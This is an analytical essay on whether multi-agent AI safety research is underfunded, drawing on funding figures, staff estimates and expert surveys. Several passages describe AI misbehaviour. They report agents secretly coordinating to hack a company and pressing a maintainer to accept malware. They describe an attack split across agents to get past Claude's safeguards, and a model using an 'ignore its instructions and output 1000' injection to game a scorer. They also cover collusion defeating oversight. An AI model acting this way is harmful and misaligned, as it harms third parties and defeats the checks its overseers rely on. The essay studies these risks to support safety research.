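A patchwork would be hard to test because it could form without anyone planning it, at no clear moment, and people might not recognize it immediately. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for groups of agents that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily with one another.

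They also propose four layers of defense: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety measures for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade in an environment separated from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers back each other up only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer misses 10% of dangerous events. If the misses are independent, all four layers will miss one dangerous event in 10,000. If the same weakness defeats every layer, they could miss close to one in ten.

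Nobody has shown that the market that *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes would work at scale. Separating agents from the real economy would also remove much of their commercial value, so a company would have little reason to strictly separate its own agents while competitors didn't.

Still, the proposal and the 2026 funding call that DeepMind joined show that the company is willing to present multi-agent research as safety research. Its researchers even cite the difficulty of assigning responsibility as a problem that needs attention, while Delaney and colleagues expected that difficulty to put companies off. But DeepMind was already the exception in 2024, so its interest is weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI.

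Recent incidents may be strengthening the other companies' incentives. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes three from the past year. OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware, and hackers got around the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude by splitting an attack among several agents. All three caused bad publicity for a named developer, so companies have a reputation to protect here. However, each case involved only one developer's agents, so it was easy to tell whose they were. These incidents don't show what would happen if agents from several companies caused harm together.

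### Product risks that companies study less

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It covered 383 company papers because it included Meta and Microsoft and used a broader definition of safety. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Only 4% of all the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses such as medicine and finance, or harms such as persuasion and misinformation.

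Strauss and colleagues give a plausible commercial explanation. Companies have the records of how people use their products, but research that revealed harm could hurt sales or help someone sue them. Outside researchers would be more willing to publish such research but don't have the records.

I doubt that this explains most of the gap, because only 6% of university papers dealt with the same areas. Missing data could account for some of that, but academics can study many of these risks without company records.

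The companies were about twice as likely as the universities to write about accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors (about 24 of 1,527 papers, compared with 28 of 3,578). They were about a third as likely to write about misinformation (8 papers, compared with 53). These counts give each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. The pattern roughly fits the usefulness incentive, since an inaccurate chatbot is a worse product, while misinformation often harms people who aren't the company's customers. However, the numbers are small and come from a keyword search of titles and abstracts.

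Published papers may also be becoming a less reliable guide to company research. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind, which may be withholding work for competitive reasons.

### Does company research make independent funding more necessary, or less?

*The case for independent AI safety funding*, a grant-maker's appeal to donors, argues that companies have an incentive to prefer safety measures that help them financially and to play down risks that would hurt their products. Outside researchers may also feel freer to criticize a company than its own staff do, and smaller groups can try new methods, such as control, that companies later adopt.

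Other parts of the appeal are less convincing. It says companies largely neglect research on adversarial attacks, but robustness, which includes such research, was the third-largest category in the 2024 count. It also says companies don't focus on training newcomers, which is no longer true of Anthropic.

The argument is strongest for safety evaluations. A company has a reason to design tests that its own models will pass. It can pay an outside firm to design them instead, but a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, as some financial auditors have been. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support work on evaluations no matter how much of it companies do.

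For most other topics, heavy company spending is a reason for donors to go elsewhere. Suppose a donor thinks that single-model alignment and multi-agent safety each deserve $100 million, and companies already spend $150 million on the first and nothing on the second. A donor with $50 million should give all of it to multi-agent safety, even though they consider the two equally important. Delaney and colleagues warn that funders who ignore company research may duplicate it. *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, a follow-up by Delaney and Guest, argues that governments and philanthropists should fill those gaps.

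This reasoning assumes that company research can replace independent research on the same topic. But unpublished results are little use to outsiders, and a company's assurances about its own model are worth less than an independent check. In a comment on the 2024 count, Ryan Greenblatt, who has led research on control outside the companies, said that researchers outside the companies had probably produced more safety progress in total. If so, donors who left a topic entirely to companies could lose some of the best work on it.

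Companies can influence outside research even when they don't pay for it. Anthropic has published a list of open problems for researchers who want to know what AI developers would find useful. Independent researchers who work from such a list are more likely to produce results that a developer will use, but their research also moves closer to the companies' priorities.

A donor still has to decide which gaps are worth filling. Delaney and colleagues didn't assess how promising each category was, and a company may ignore a topic because it expects the research to fail.

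## How much support do multi-agent and other minority programs receive?

Counts of company papers leave out nonprofits, universities and independent researchers, so they can't show how small multi-agent safety is across the whole field. Staff numbers give a better idea, and the most complete ones are in the 2025 edition of a yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety. The review sorts the field into about 70 research programs and gives rough estimates of how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on most of them.

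### Staff

The 2025 edition was the first with a section for "multi-agent first" programs, and that section lists six. The table compares them with two large interpretability programs and three small theoretical ones. Outputs are papers or posts, usually from the twelve months to November 2025.

| Program | Aim | FTEs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Use game theory to predict how groups of AI agents behave | 10 | 12 |
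| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Test and audit systems made up of several AIs | 10–15 | 12 |
| Aligned to who? | Take account of people's differing values and cultures | 5–15 | 9 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Derive an AI's values from idealized civic deliberation | 5–10 | 8 |
| Aligning what? | Align institutions, economies and other wholes instead of single agents | 5–10 | 13 |
| Aligning to context | Fit AI into roles and practices that people already have | 5 | 8 |
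| **All six** | | **40–65** | **62** |
| Reverse engineering | Find the working parts of a model and what each one computes | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into interpretable features | 50–100 | 44 |
| Natural abstractions | Explain how concepts form and carry over between minds | 1–10 | 10 |
| Tiling agents | Keep an AI aligned when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 4 |
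| Learning-theoretic agenda | Build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment | 3 | 6 |

Only the first two programs work on multi-agent safety in the strict sense, and together they have 20–25 FTEs. The other four deal mostly with people and institutions with different aims, so they too are decentralized by subject.

The programs with staff figures have a total of roughly 1,100 FTEs if all the low guesses are right, and 2,900 if all the high ones are. The six multi-agent programs have 3.5% of the low total and 2.3% of the high one. Multi-agent safety in the strict sense has 1–2%, so it is underfunded on the share test, but so are most of the other programs. The six multi-agent programs average 7–11 FTEs each, more than most of the theoretical programs have.

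These numbers are rough guesses, and some of the ranges span a factor of ten. At least five researchers, including Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, appear under both the theory program and the tools program, so the strict total may count some people twice. Coefficient Giving, which pays for much of the research in the review, also funded the review.

The search probably missed some multi-agent research. According to the review's *Methodology*, the compilers looked for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and added forum posts and the papers of about 120 safety researchers. A paper on bargaining between software agents could easily contain none of those phrases. The compilers warn that the omission of a paper or researcher isn't strong evidence of irrelevance.

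The multi-agent programs look much less neglected when measured by outputs. Their 62 outputs are about 8% of the roughly 800 links in the review, close to their share of programs (six of 70). They have at least one output per FTE, while reverse engineering has about one for every three to six FTEs. This difference doesn't show that multi-agent researchers are several times as productive, because the compilers discarded most of the links they collected and may have been choosier in crowded areas. Many multi-agent papers also come from professors who work on safety only part of the time and could easily be left out of a guess at full-time staff.

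### What Open Philanthropy paid for in 2024

Grant totals by topic are harder to find than staff figures because somebody has to sort the grants by hand. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an October 2024 forum post, did this for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), classifying most grants from their names alone. Open Philanthropy had made $28 million in technical safety grants that year, of which 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so covered interpretability, robustness, value alignment, forecasting, fieldbuilding and everything else.

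This count had no separate category for multi-agent safety. Any grants for it were either in the small remainder or among the benchmarks, so by the share test the field's largest donor almost certainly underfunded it in 2024.

However, the same was true of most single-model alignment research, such as work on making a model more honest. Excluding evaluations, Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. It paid for many training programs from a separate budget, so the real total for fieldbuilding was higher. If Open Philanthropy had a bias that year, it was toward evaluating AI systems, whether or not they interacted.

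The 68% is also weak evidence of a lasting preference, because most of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals on benchmarks for language models. One call can account for most of a year's technical grants, so the choice of the next call matters a great deal. The next large call, in 2025, had 21 research areas and covered interacting systems only in part. Nobody seems to have repeated the count by topic since, so it isn't clear how much of Coefficient's much larger recent giving has gone to work on interacting systems.

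### The specialist funder

The Cooperative AI Foundation specializes in this area, and its grants have been small. By July 2025 it had listed 17 grants, 12 of them made between 2021 and the end of 2024, and another four were still unpublished. The 17 listed grants total about $3.7 million, little more than two average Coefficient grants. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports that FAR.AI, a single safety research organization, raised that sum in commitments in 2025 alone, from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

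All of the first 12 grants went to university researchers. One of the largest, $500,000, went to a Carnegie Mellon lab that studies the game theory of cooperation between advanced agents. A smaller grant of $134,175 paid for a contest run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which contestants trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in DeepMind's Melting Pot tests. It drew 672 entries from 117 teams. Recipients of the later five grants included organizations outside universities, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk and a peace research institute in Stockholm. Although these grants fund research on decentralized subjects, most of the money has gone to established institutions, which does little for independent researchers.

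The sums are small even though many people are interested. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 240 applications for its 2026 PhD fellowships, up 35% from the year before. *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) lists 14 fellows, an acceptance rate of 5.8%, which is about the same as for MATS.

### The joint call of 2026

In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) in a call worth up to $10 million, nearly three times the value of those 17 grants. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for a pilot study or other focused project, or between $300,000 and $1 million for a more ambitious one. Projects last one or two years. The full $10 million would fund ten projects at $1 million each, or 33 at $300,000 each.

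If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including computing, $10 million would pay for 25 researchers for two years. That would roughly double the staff that the shallow review found in multi-agent safety. The same $10 million is about a sixteenth of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.

The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners divided the research they wanted into four clusters:

- Testbeds in which many advanced agents interact for long periods, with realistic tools, memory and budgets. The funders stress this cluster because results from the other three are hard to compare without shared test environments.
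- The science of agent networks, such as how a group's abilities change as it grows, or whether a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has.
- Infrastructure for identity, reputation and binding commitments. Methods designed for people often don't carry over. An agent with a bad reputation, for example, can come back as a fresh copy under a new name.
- Oversight and control, which includes spotting collusion from incomplete records and tracing a failure to the agent or instruction that caused it.

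The partners wrote all three documents that the agenda draws on: DeepMind's *Distributional AGI Safety*, ARIA's case for its Scaling Trust program, and the foundation's report on multi-agent risks. As with Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, the funders are most willing to pay for work they already understand.

The call excludes proposals on a single agent's alignment or interpretability. It also excludes solutions in which one owner controls all the agents, because its subject is agents with different owners. The funders rule out simple games too, unless applicants have a credible way to extend the results to realistic agents. That will exclude some traditional academic work on cooperation, including projects similar to ones the foundation used to fund. Applicants proposing a study like *Corrupted by Reasoning*, in which language models play public goods games, would need to explain convincingly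 what the results imply for agents with tools and long memories.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* also excludes AI that helps people cooperate, research on concentrated power, and purely conceptual work. Andy Williams's work on decentralized collective intelligence would probably count as purely conceptual unless it came with a technical plan. Someone who wants to study how several communities could share control of an AI system would have to seek funding elsewhere, even though the subject is plainly decentralized.

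The Cooperative AI Foundation asked applicants to identify a failure of markets, coordination or incentives that makes a commercial solution unlikely. This partly addresses the worry that donors pay for what companies would do anyway. Independent researchers could apply, but they needed a fiscal sponsor or a nonprofit affiliation to receive money, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Schmidt Sciences lets the projects it funds spend at most 10% on overhead.

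Applications closed in August, and the funders expected to announce awards in the autumn. As of October 26, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any on its blog. Until the awards are public, nobody can tell whether new groups or the usual university labs will get most of the money.

### Scaling Trust and other sources

ARIA's Scaling Trust program, at nearly £50 million (about $67 million), is much larger than the joint call. It makes grants of up to £3 million for projects of up to 18 months, and reviews applications every quarter. The program centers on an "Arena" in Britain. According to ARIA, agents there will run organizations in a small economy, making payments, operating machines and selling real products, while teams compete for a prize pool of several million pounds.

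ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a first group of nine teams, seven on tools and two on theory. The Institute for Decentralized AI, which also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, is automating the design of rules for how agents interact. A Cambridge team is embedding watermarks in the movements of robots so others can verify which control system a robot is running. One theory project is about models that learn to produce a checkable proof with each answer.

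Only some of this is safety research. One of the nine teams provides manufacturing data to other teams, and the program's main purpose is to let agents do business securely. Secure transactions would prevent some serious harms, but they would also make agents more useful and speed up their adoption. The joint call excludes work that mainly improves agents' ability to cooperate, so some Scaling Trust projects would not have qualified for it.

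Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security is open to individuals and companies as well as nonprofits. Grants typically range from $10,000 to over $300,000. The institute awards $4.5–5.5 million a year across all its research areas, so multi-agent projects probably get only part of that.

Foresight, Scaling Trust and the joint call would together provide about $82 million for multi-agent safety in one year, on the generous assumptions that all of Foresight's and Scaling Trust's money counts and that ARIA spends the whole Scaling Trust budget in that year. That would be 4% of the combined total if added to the $1.85 billion that philanthropic funders expect to give in 2026. The true share from these three sources is probably nearer 1%. Multi-agent safety still meets the share test for being underfunded, though it has much more money than it did in 2024.

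Macroscopic could change this estimate more than any other funder. It expects to give $100 million in 2026, and cooperation between advanced AI systems is one of its three priorities in AI safety, according to Manifund. A third of that money would be more than three times the joint call. But Macroscopic doesn't publish how much it gives to each priority, and it could spend most of the money on the other two, misuse and the welfare of AI systems.

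### Plural values and concentrated power

Research on people's differing values has a few scattered funders and no large program. The shallow review names the Future of Life Institute as a supporter of two of the six multi-agent programs, "Aligned to who?" and "Aligning what?", but gives no amounts. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid $233,264 for a Harvard project on how an AI system should act for a group whose members disagree.

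One method in that project, called Nash welfare, multiplies people's scores for each option instead of adding them. Suppose Ann scores one option 9 and Ben scores it 1, while both score another option 4. The first has the higher sum, 10 against 8, but the second has the higher product, 16 against 9, so Nash welfare favors the more equal option. If Ann doubled all of her scores, both products would double and the ranking would stay the same. The method therefore doesn't require knowing whether a point on Ann's scale represents as strong a preference as a point on Ben's, which matters for an AI system that can observe what people choose but not how much they care.

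The Foresight Institute comes closest to funding what Williams wants. Its *Safe multi agent scenarios* research area includes AI that enhances collective intelligence and helps groups coordinate around shared preferences. Past projects include work by independent researchers and by the Cooperative AI Foundation, which also funds work in this field. Williams's claim that the mainstream has "soft-censored" the idea is hard to reconcile with an open call for such similar work, though the grants are far too small for the large pilot Williams has in mind.

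Money for work on concentrated power is even harder to count. Jaan Tallinn's published priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, limits on data centers and ways to switch AI systems off, none of which is specifically about interacting systems or plural values. The $31 million that the fund's freedom track allocated in 2026 can't simply be counted as support for decentralized subjects. The track's name suggests that it would fund research on concentrated power, but one of its larger grants in 2025 went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

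The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a clearer example, a funding call of about $10 million that closed in October. Astralis, working with Macroscopic, wants to give a wider range of democratic countries influence over AI, which the United States and China dominate. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million. The total is as large as that of the joint multi-agent call, but the money goes to researchers, writers and conveners working on what those countries can do, so a computer scientist who studies how agents collude would gain little from it.

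### How 53 experts rated multi-agent research

A small share is a problem only if the work deserves more. The most useful ratings come from *Expert Survey*, in which O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work by their agreement with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first was that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues called an area's average rating on the first statement its importance and on the second its tractability, and multiplied the two to score its promise out of 25.

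All six multi-agent areas came in the top 18:

| Area | Rank | Promise | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems | 7 | 18.35 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) |
| Security of multi-agent systems | 8 | 18.29 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |
| Safety and unexpected abilities when agents interact | 11 | 17.63 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) |
| Transparency and communication between agents | 16 | 17.00 | 4.00 (5) | 4.25 (4) |
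| Detecting and preventing collusion | 17 | 16.83 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) |
| Network effects and instability | 18 | 16.61 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) |

This survey suits the merit test better than most because its second statement is about what more money would achieve. That statement also describes almost exactly what the joint call offers, except that the experts were judging $10 million for each of these areas, while the call spreads $10 million over all of them.

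The survey's weakness is its small number of raters. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and 53 responded, which is 10.3%, though they report 10.6%. The areas averaged about five ratings each, and 29 had too few to be ranked, which left 76. A single rating can therefore change an area's rank considerably. If one of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent evaluations had answered 3 instead of 5, the area's average importance would have been 4.14, its promise score about 17.2, and its rank 14th instead of 7th. That all six areas did well is stronger evidence than any one rank, but much the same few people probably rated all six.

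Those people were also probably specialists. O'Brien and colleagues invited researchers who had first-authored important papers in each area and asked respondents to choose categories that matched their expertise. Multi-agent researchers would likely favor their own field, but specialists in other areas also rated their own fields, and some were much less generous. Areas of machine learning theory, such as how the training method influences what a network learns, finished near the bottom. Self-interest would therefore explain the high ranks only if multi-agent researchers were unusually partial to their own field. That is possible in a young field that attracts enthusiasts, and seven people are too few to rule it out.

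The result of the merit test also depends heavily on how a funder turns these ratings into money. Multi-agent research would get a third of a budget split equally among the top 18 areas, but 6% of one split equally among all 105. Multi-agent safety has 1–2% of the staff in the shallow review, which is below both figures. This evidence tentatively suggests that it is underfunded on the merit test as well, though the survey closed in March 2025, before Scaling Trust had made its first grants and more than a year before the joint call.

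O'Brien and colleagues call testbeds for multi-agent systems "undercapitalized relative to risk". This claim goes slightly beyond their data, because they asked how valuable more funding would be but not how much each area already had.

Two research areas concerned with differing values also scored well. Managing conflicts between values came 10th, with a promise score of 18, and pluralistic value alignment came 19th, with 16. Each had only four raters. Both areas are underfunded on the share test, and the ratings suggest they are underfunded on the merit test too, but the evidence is weaker than for multi-agent safety.

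The survey gives much less support to the view that interpretability should be a small field. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th with a score of 17.5, almost level with the third-placed multi-agent area. Despite the similar scores, the review's programs on the inner workings of models have about 380–930 FTEs, roughly 20 to 40 times as many as multi-agent safety in the strict sense. Some of that gap could be reasonable, since interpretability has many more separate problems to work on, but justifying all of it from these ratings would take a strong argument.

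### AE Studio's survey and its neglected approaches

A larger survey found different preferences among researchers. In early 2024, AE Studio, a technology company that does its own alignment research, recruited about 125 alignment researchers through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, promising to donate $40 for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents considered evaluations and interpretability the most promising directions. Training methods that remove deception or make a model's goals more robust came next, followed by plans to have AI solve alignment. Theoretical work came last.

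We can't tell from the survey whether multi-agent safety meets the merit test, because AE Studio took its categories from an earlier edition of the shallow review, and the compilers didn't add a multi-agent section until 2025. The survey does provide evidence about theory programs such as natural abstractions and tiling agents. These are tiny, so they are underfunded on the share test, but neither survey supports giving them more money on the merit test. Both groups of researchers also rated evaluations highly, which makes Open Philanthropy's heavy spending on them in 2024 look less odd.

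About 60% of AE Studio's respondents had been in the field for less than two years, and most were under 30. Many probably learned what counts as promising from training programs and mentors that the same few funders support. Respondents were also good at predicting which directions other researchers favored. A newcomer with that ability knows which topics will please an employer, and could come to find those topics more promising without noticing why.

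Most respondents, though, doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio takes this as support for its own program, which looks for overlooked ideas and quickly prototypes them. It also suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability partly because progress there is easier to measure and carries more prestige.

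AE Studio has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and acknowledges that its favored approaches would mostly be in the unpopular theory category. Its respondents can, without contradiction, want more variety and still rate each unfamiliar option poorly, because a portfolio may need some long shots that few people would pick individually. But a general wish for more variety doesn't help a donor choose among countless neglected ideas. AE Studio funds its own work, so it doesn't have to persuade donors. The shallow review lists three outputs and 15 FTEs for its program, as many FTEs as the highest guess for any of the six multi-agent programs.

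## Is the gap a bias or a reasonable judgment of merit?

By a rough count, 1–2% of AI safety staff work on multi-agent safety, although the few experts who rated its research areas thought highly of them. A funder could accept this and still defend the present allocation, because single-model alignment might have to come first, produce useful results sooner, or attract better proposals. Even if these reasons are weak, that wouldn't show that funders reject multi-agent proposals as good as the ones they accept.

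### Does single-model alignment have to come first?

The simplest defense of the gap is that people who can't make one AI system safe can't make many safe. Advocates of multi-agent research accept part of this argument. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that getting an AI system to do what even one person wants was still difficult in many domains, and that this was perhaps why most safety research had concentrated on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and 43 co-authors, calls multi-agent settings "strictly more complex" than the single-system problem, which is far from solved.

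Critch and Krueger sort research by how many people and how many AI systems it involves. In "single/single" research, one person, or one institution acting as a unit, hands tasks to one AI system. In "multi/multi" research, many people hand tasks to many systems. Of the 29 research directions in their agenda, 12 are single/single and only four are multi/multi. They decline to rank the directions, so the agenda isn't an argument that single-model alignment gets too much money.

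Critch and Krueger do argue that single/single situations won't last. Suppose a company learns to make a powerful AI system do exactly what it wants. Outsiders will seek a share of control, and the company's founders may disagree about how to use the system. The company can make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. If it is right, success at single-model alignment will soon leave the world with many powerful systems serving people who want different things.

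It is less clear whether anyone needs to prepare for this in advance. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which countries signed in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, and to the engineers who agreed on the internet's basic protocols without any formal hierarchy. Pessimists can point to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms made the stock market plunge, or to the First World War, when generals had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun. Critch and Krueger don't predict which of these AI will resemble, but they think it wise to work out the technical problems before the world urgently needs the answers.

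This supports starting some multi-agent research early, but it doesn't show how much. The ozone example is also less reassuring than it was in 2020, because 14 years is a very long time at the current pace of AI progress.

The first of two stronger replies from Hammond and colleagues is that alignment isn't enough. Two agents might each bargain faithfully for their owners, hold out for better terms, and lose a deal both owners wanted. In theory, even capable, aligned agents with nearly identical goals can produce disastrous results together.

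The other reply is that many methods for making a single model safe already use several models. Debate and many oversight schemes, for example, rely on one model to expose another's mistakes. These methods fail if the models collude, and Hammond and colleagues found very few investigations of how robust these methods are to collusion. Single-model alignment may depend on research into collusion, so that research can't wait until single-model alignment is finished. This argument should persuade even a funder who cares only about single models, but it doesn't support every multi-agent topic equally. Such a funder could pay for tests of collusion and still ignore bargaining between different companies' agents.

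The value of working on multi-agent safety also depends on how optimistic a funder is about single-model alignment. Suppose a good outcome requires solving both problems. If single-model alignment has a 50% chance of success, and multi-agent safety has a 20% chance once alignment is solved, the chance of a good outcome is 10%. Adding five percentage points to the multi-agent chance raises this to 12.5%, while adding five to the single-model chance raises it only to 11%. If the chances are instead 10% for single-model alignment and 50% for multi-agent safety, the chance of a good outcome starts at 5%. Adding five points to the multi-agent chance then raises it to 5.5%, while adding five to the single-model chance raises it to 7.5%.

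So people who are very pessimistic about aligning even one model have good reason to concentrate on it, while people who think that problem is going fairly well have good reason to work on other problems. The example assumes that gaining five points takes the same resources in both areas, but it may well take less where fewer people have worked.

### Testable results, deadlines and the newest models

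Single-model research often produces a clear result within months. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy favored such work and set a high bar for purely conceptual research, which is reasonable for a funder that wants to learn from its mistakes. Andy Williams's complaint that labs demand proof before paying for scale is partly about this preference.

But many multi-agent experiments are just as easy to run. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat, a small downloadable model, on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, such as telling a model to ignore its instructions and output 1000. They then asked it to write movie reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried such a trick 4% of the time, and got the scorer to return 1000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never did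 so when told that a person would score them. The training supplied the idea, so the 4% doesn't indicate how often ordinary models would do this.

Jones and colleagues (2024) paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker one that had few. On one task, writing code with security holes, each model succeeded less than 3% of the time on its own. When an attacker split the task between them, the two together succeeded 43% of the time. Testing each model separately would have made both seem nearly harmless for this purpose.

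Both experiments involved only two models. It is much harder to test how thousands of agents with different owners would behave over several months, and Hammond and colleagues themselves call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments. A preference for testable work therefore justifies choosing carefully among multi-agent projects, but not avoiding the whole subject.

Another defense of the gap is that AGI may arrive within a few years, in which case research that needs a decade will come too late. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, a forum post about how to organize the field, reports that many funders concentrate on state-of-the-art models because they think these are already close to AGI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute acted on a similar concern when it moved away from agent foundations. In 2020, Critch and Krueger cited a survey in which AI researchers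 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Most forecasts are now far shorter, which makes the argument stronger.

Short timelines, though, are also a reason to work on multi-agent safety soon, because they leave less time between the first powerful system and the many that follow. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues attributed the subject's neglect partly to the rarity of advanced multi-agent systems. That explanation is already weaker, given the past year's incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents coordinated to cause harm. Short timelines are a much better argument against slow theoretical programs, whether they concern one system or many, than against multi-agent safety in general.

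Some research also needs the newest models, which is a reason to favor companies over small groups but not to favor one subject over another. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* exaggerates the problem for small groups by saying they are largely limited to models the size of GPT-2. Jones and colleagues used a downloadable model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as the small version of GPT-2.

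Finally, funders may receive few strong proposals on other subjects. Competition for the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowships suggests that plenty of people are interested, but it is weak evidence of how many could lead a good project. A shortage of strong proposals would justify a funder's decisions this year, but it would be a weaker defense of the field as a whole if earlier rejections had driven capable people away, as seems to have happened in some other sciences.

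### The complaint that AI safety is too scattered

Some people want more centralization. According to *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, AI safety lacks three things that large scientific efforts have had: shared infrastructure like CERN's in particle physics, a common goal as definite as sequencing the human genome, and a basic science that everyone in the field accepts. Independent researchers gather in separate online channels, each devoted to one research program, while AI companies own most of the equipment and increasingly keep their results secret.

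This is compatible with the complaint about centralization, because a field can get most of its money from one funder and still have dozens of groups that build their own tools and can't compare results. The post also criticizes the companies' influence. It argues that their fellowships and access programs encourage outsiders to work within existing frameworks, and it warns against settling on a narrow goal too early. It proposes a "CERN for AI" that would pool equipment and let a wide range of researchers use it, including economists, psychologists and anthropologists.

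Multi-agent researchers may need pooled resources more than most. One person can study GPT-2 on a modest computer, but a realistic economy of AI agents is expensive to run. The funders of the 2026 joint call already emphasize shared testbeds.

Shared infrastructure can harm other research. In the 1990s, prominent condensed matter physicists told Congress that a planned giant collider would take money from their own field, which they said had more immediate benefits, and the government cancelled it. Biologists worried that the Human Genome Project's single goal would stifle curiosity. The post doesn't estimate how much effort AI safety wastes by being scattered, so it is hard to say whether pooling that effort would be worth a similar risk.

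### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

The studies below test whether funders in other sciences penalize unusual research. None of them looked at AI safety grants, but they are the best available evidence on whether funders reject some proposals more often than others of equal quality.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a real grant competition for research on hormone-related disease, which the researchers helped an American medical school run. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who gave a total of 2,130 scores on a 10-point scale without knowing whose proposals they were reading. The researchers measured a proposal's novelty by counting the pairs of its keywords that had never appeared together in earlier medical papers.

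Very novel proposals got lower scores. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty, and among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores. In a 2012 version of the study, summarized by the Innovation Growth Lab, a one-standard-deviation increase in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points, or about seven places out of 150.

The random assignment makes this result look firmer than it is. It shows how the same proposal fares with different evaluators, but novelty can't be randomly assigned. Boudreau and colleagues therefore had to estimate the novelty penalty by comparing different proposals and adjusting for their topics, format and authors' records. They had the necessary data for only 689 of the scores. Without the adjustments, the penalty was about a tenth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They argue that the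 adjustments remove misleading differences between proposals, which is plausible, but they couldn't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

The random assignment does firmly establish that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, by roughly one point between the closest evaluators and the most distant. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more problems. The result counts against the idea that insiders favor their own subject. By analogy, an interpretability specialist might be tougher on an interpretability proposal than on one about bargaining between agents.

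Larger studies have also found a penalty for risk. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined more than 100,000 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, including how far researchers had moved from their earlier work and how much they stood out from others in their field. On all four measures, riskier grants were renewed at markedly lower rates, even after adjusting for the investigator, institution and grant. The penalty was larger for new investigators. But a renewal panel can see how a project has gone so far, and risky projects fail more often, so a lower renewal rate needn't mean that the panel dislikes risk.

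The European Research Council set out to encourage risky science, but applicants with a history of risky research were less likely to win its grants, especially early in their careers, according to a working paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022). This held even among applicants who had also published high-impact work. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2021 study which found that scientists who did novel research received lower ratings in a Swiss program.

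Not every funder shows this pattern. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) found no association between a proposal's novelty and its chance of funding at Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation. The paper presents this as evidence that funders prefer conventional ideas, but the result is at least as consistent with a funder that treats novel and conventional proposals alike.

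Reviewers could penalize unfamiliar projects without being hostile to new ideas. In an experiment reported in *Peer review* (2022), experienced reviewers scored mock proposals using another reviewer's comments. The risks described in the comments predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did. A reviewer who weighs risks this way will mark down an unfamiliar project because its problems are easier to name than its benefits. Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment on whether different scoring methods would reveal such risk aversion.

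### Chance, and the lone enthusiast

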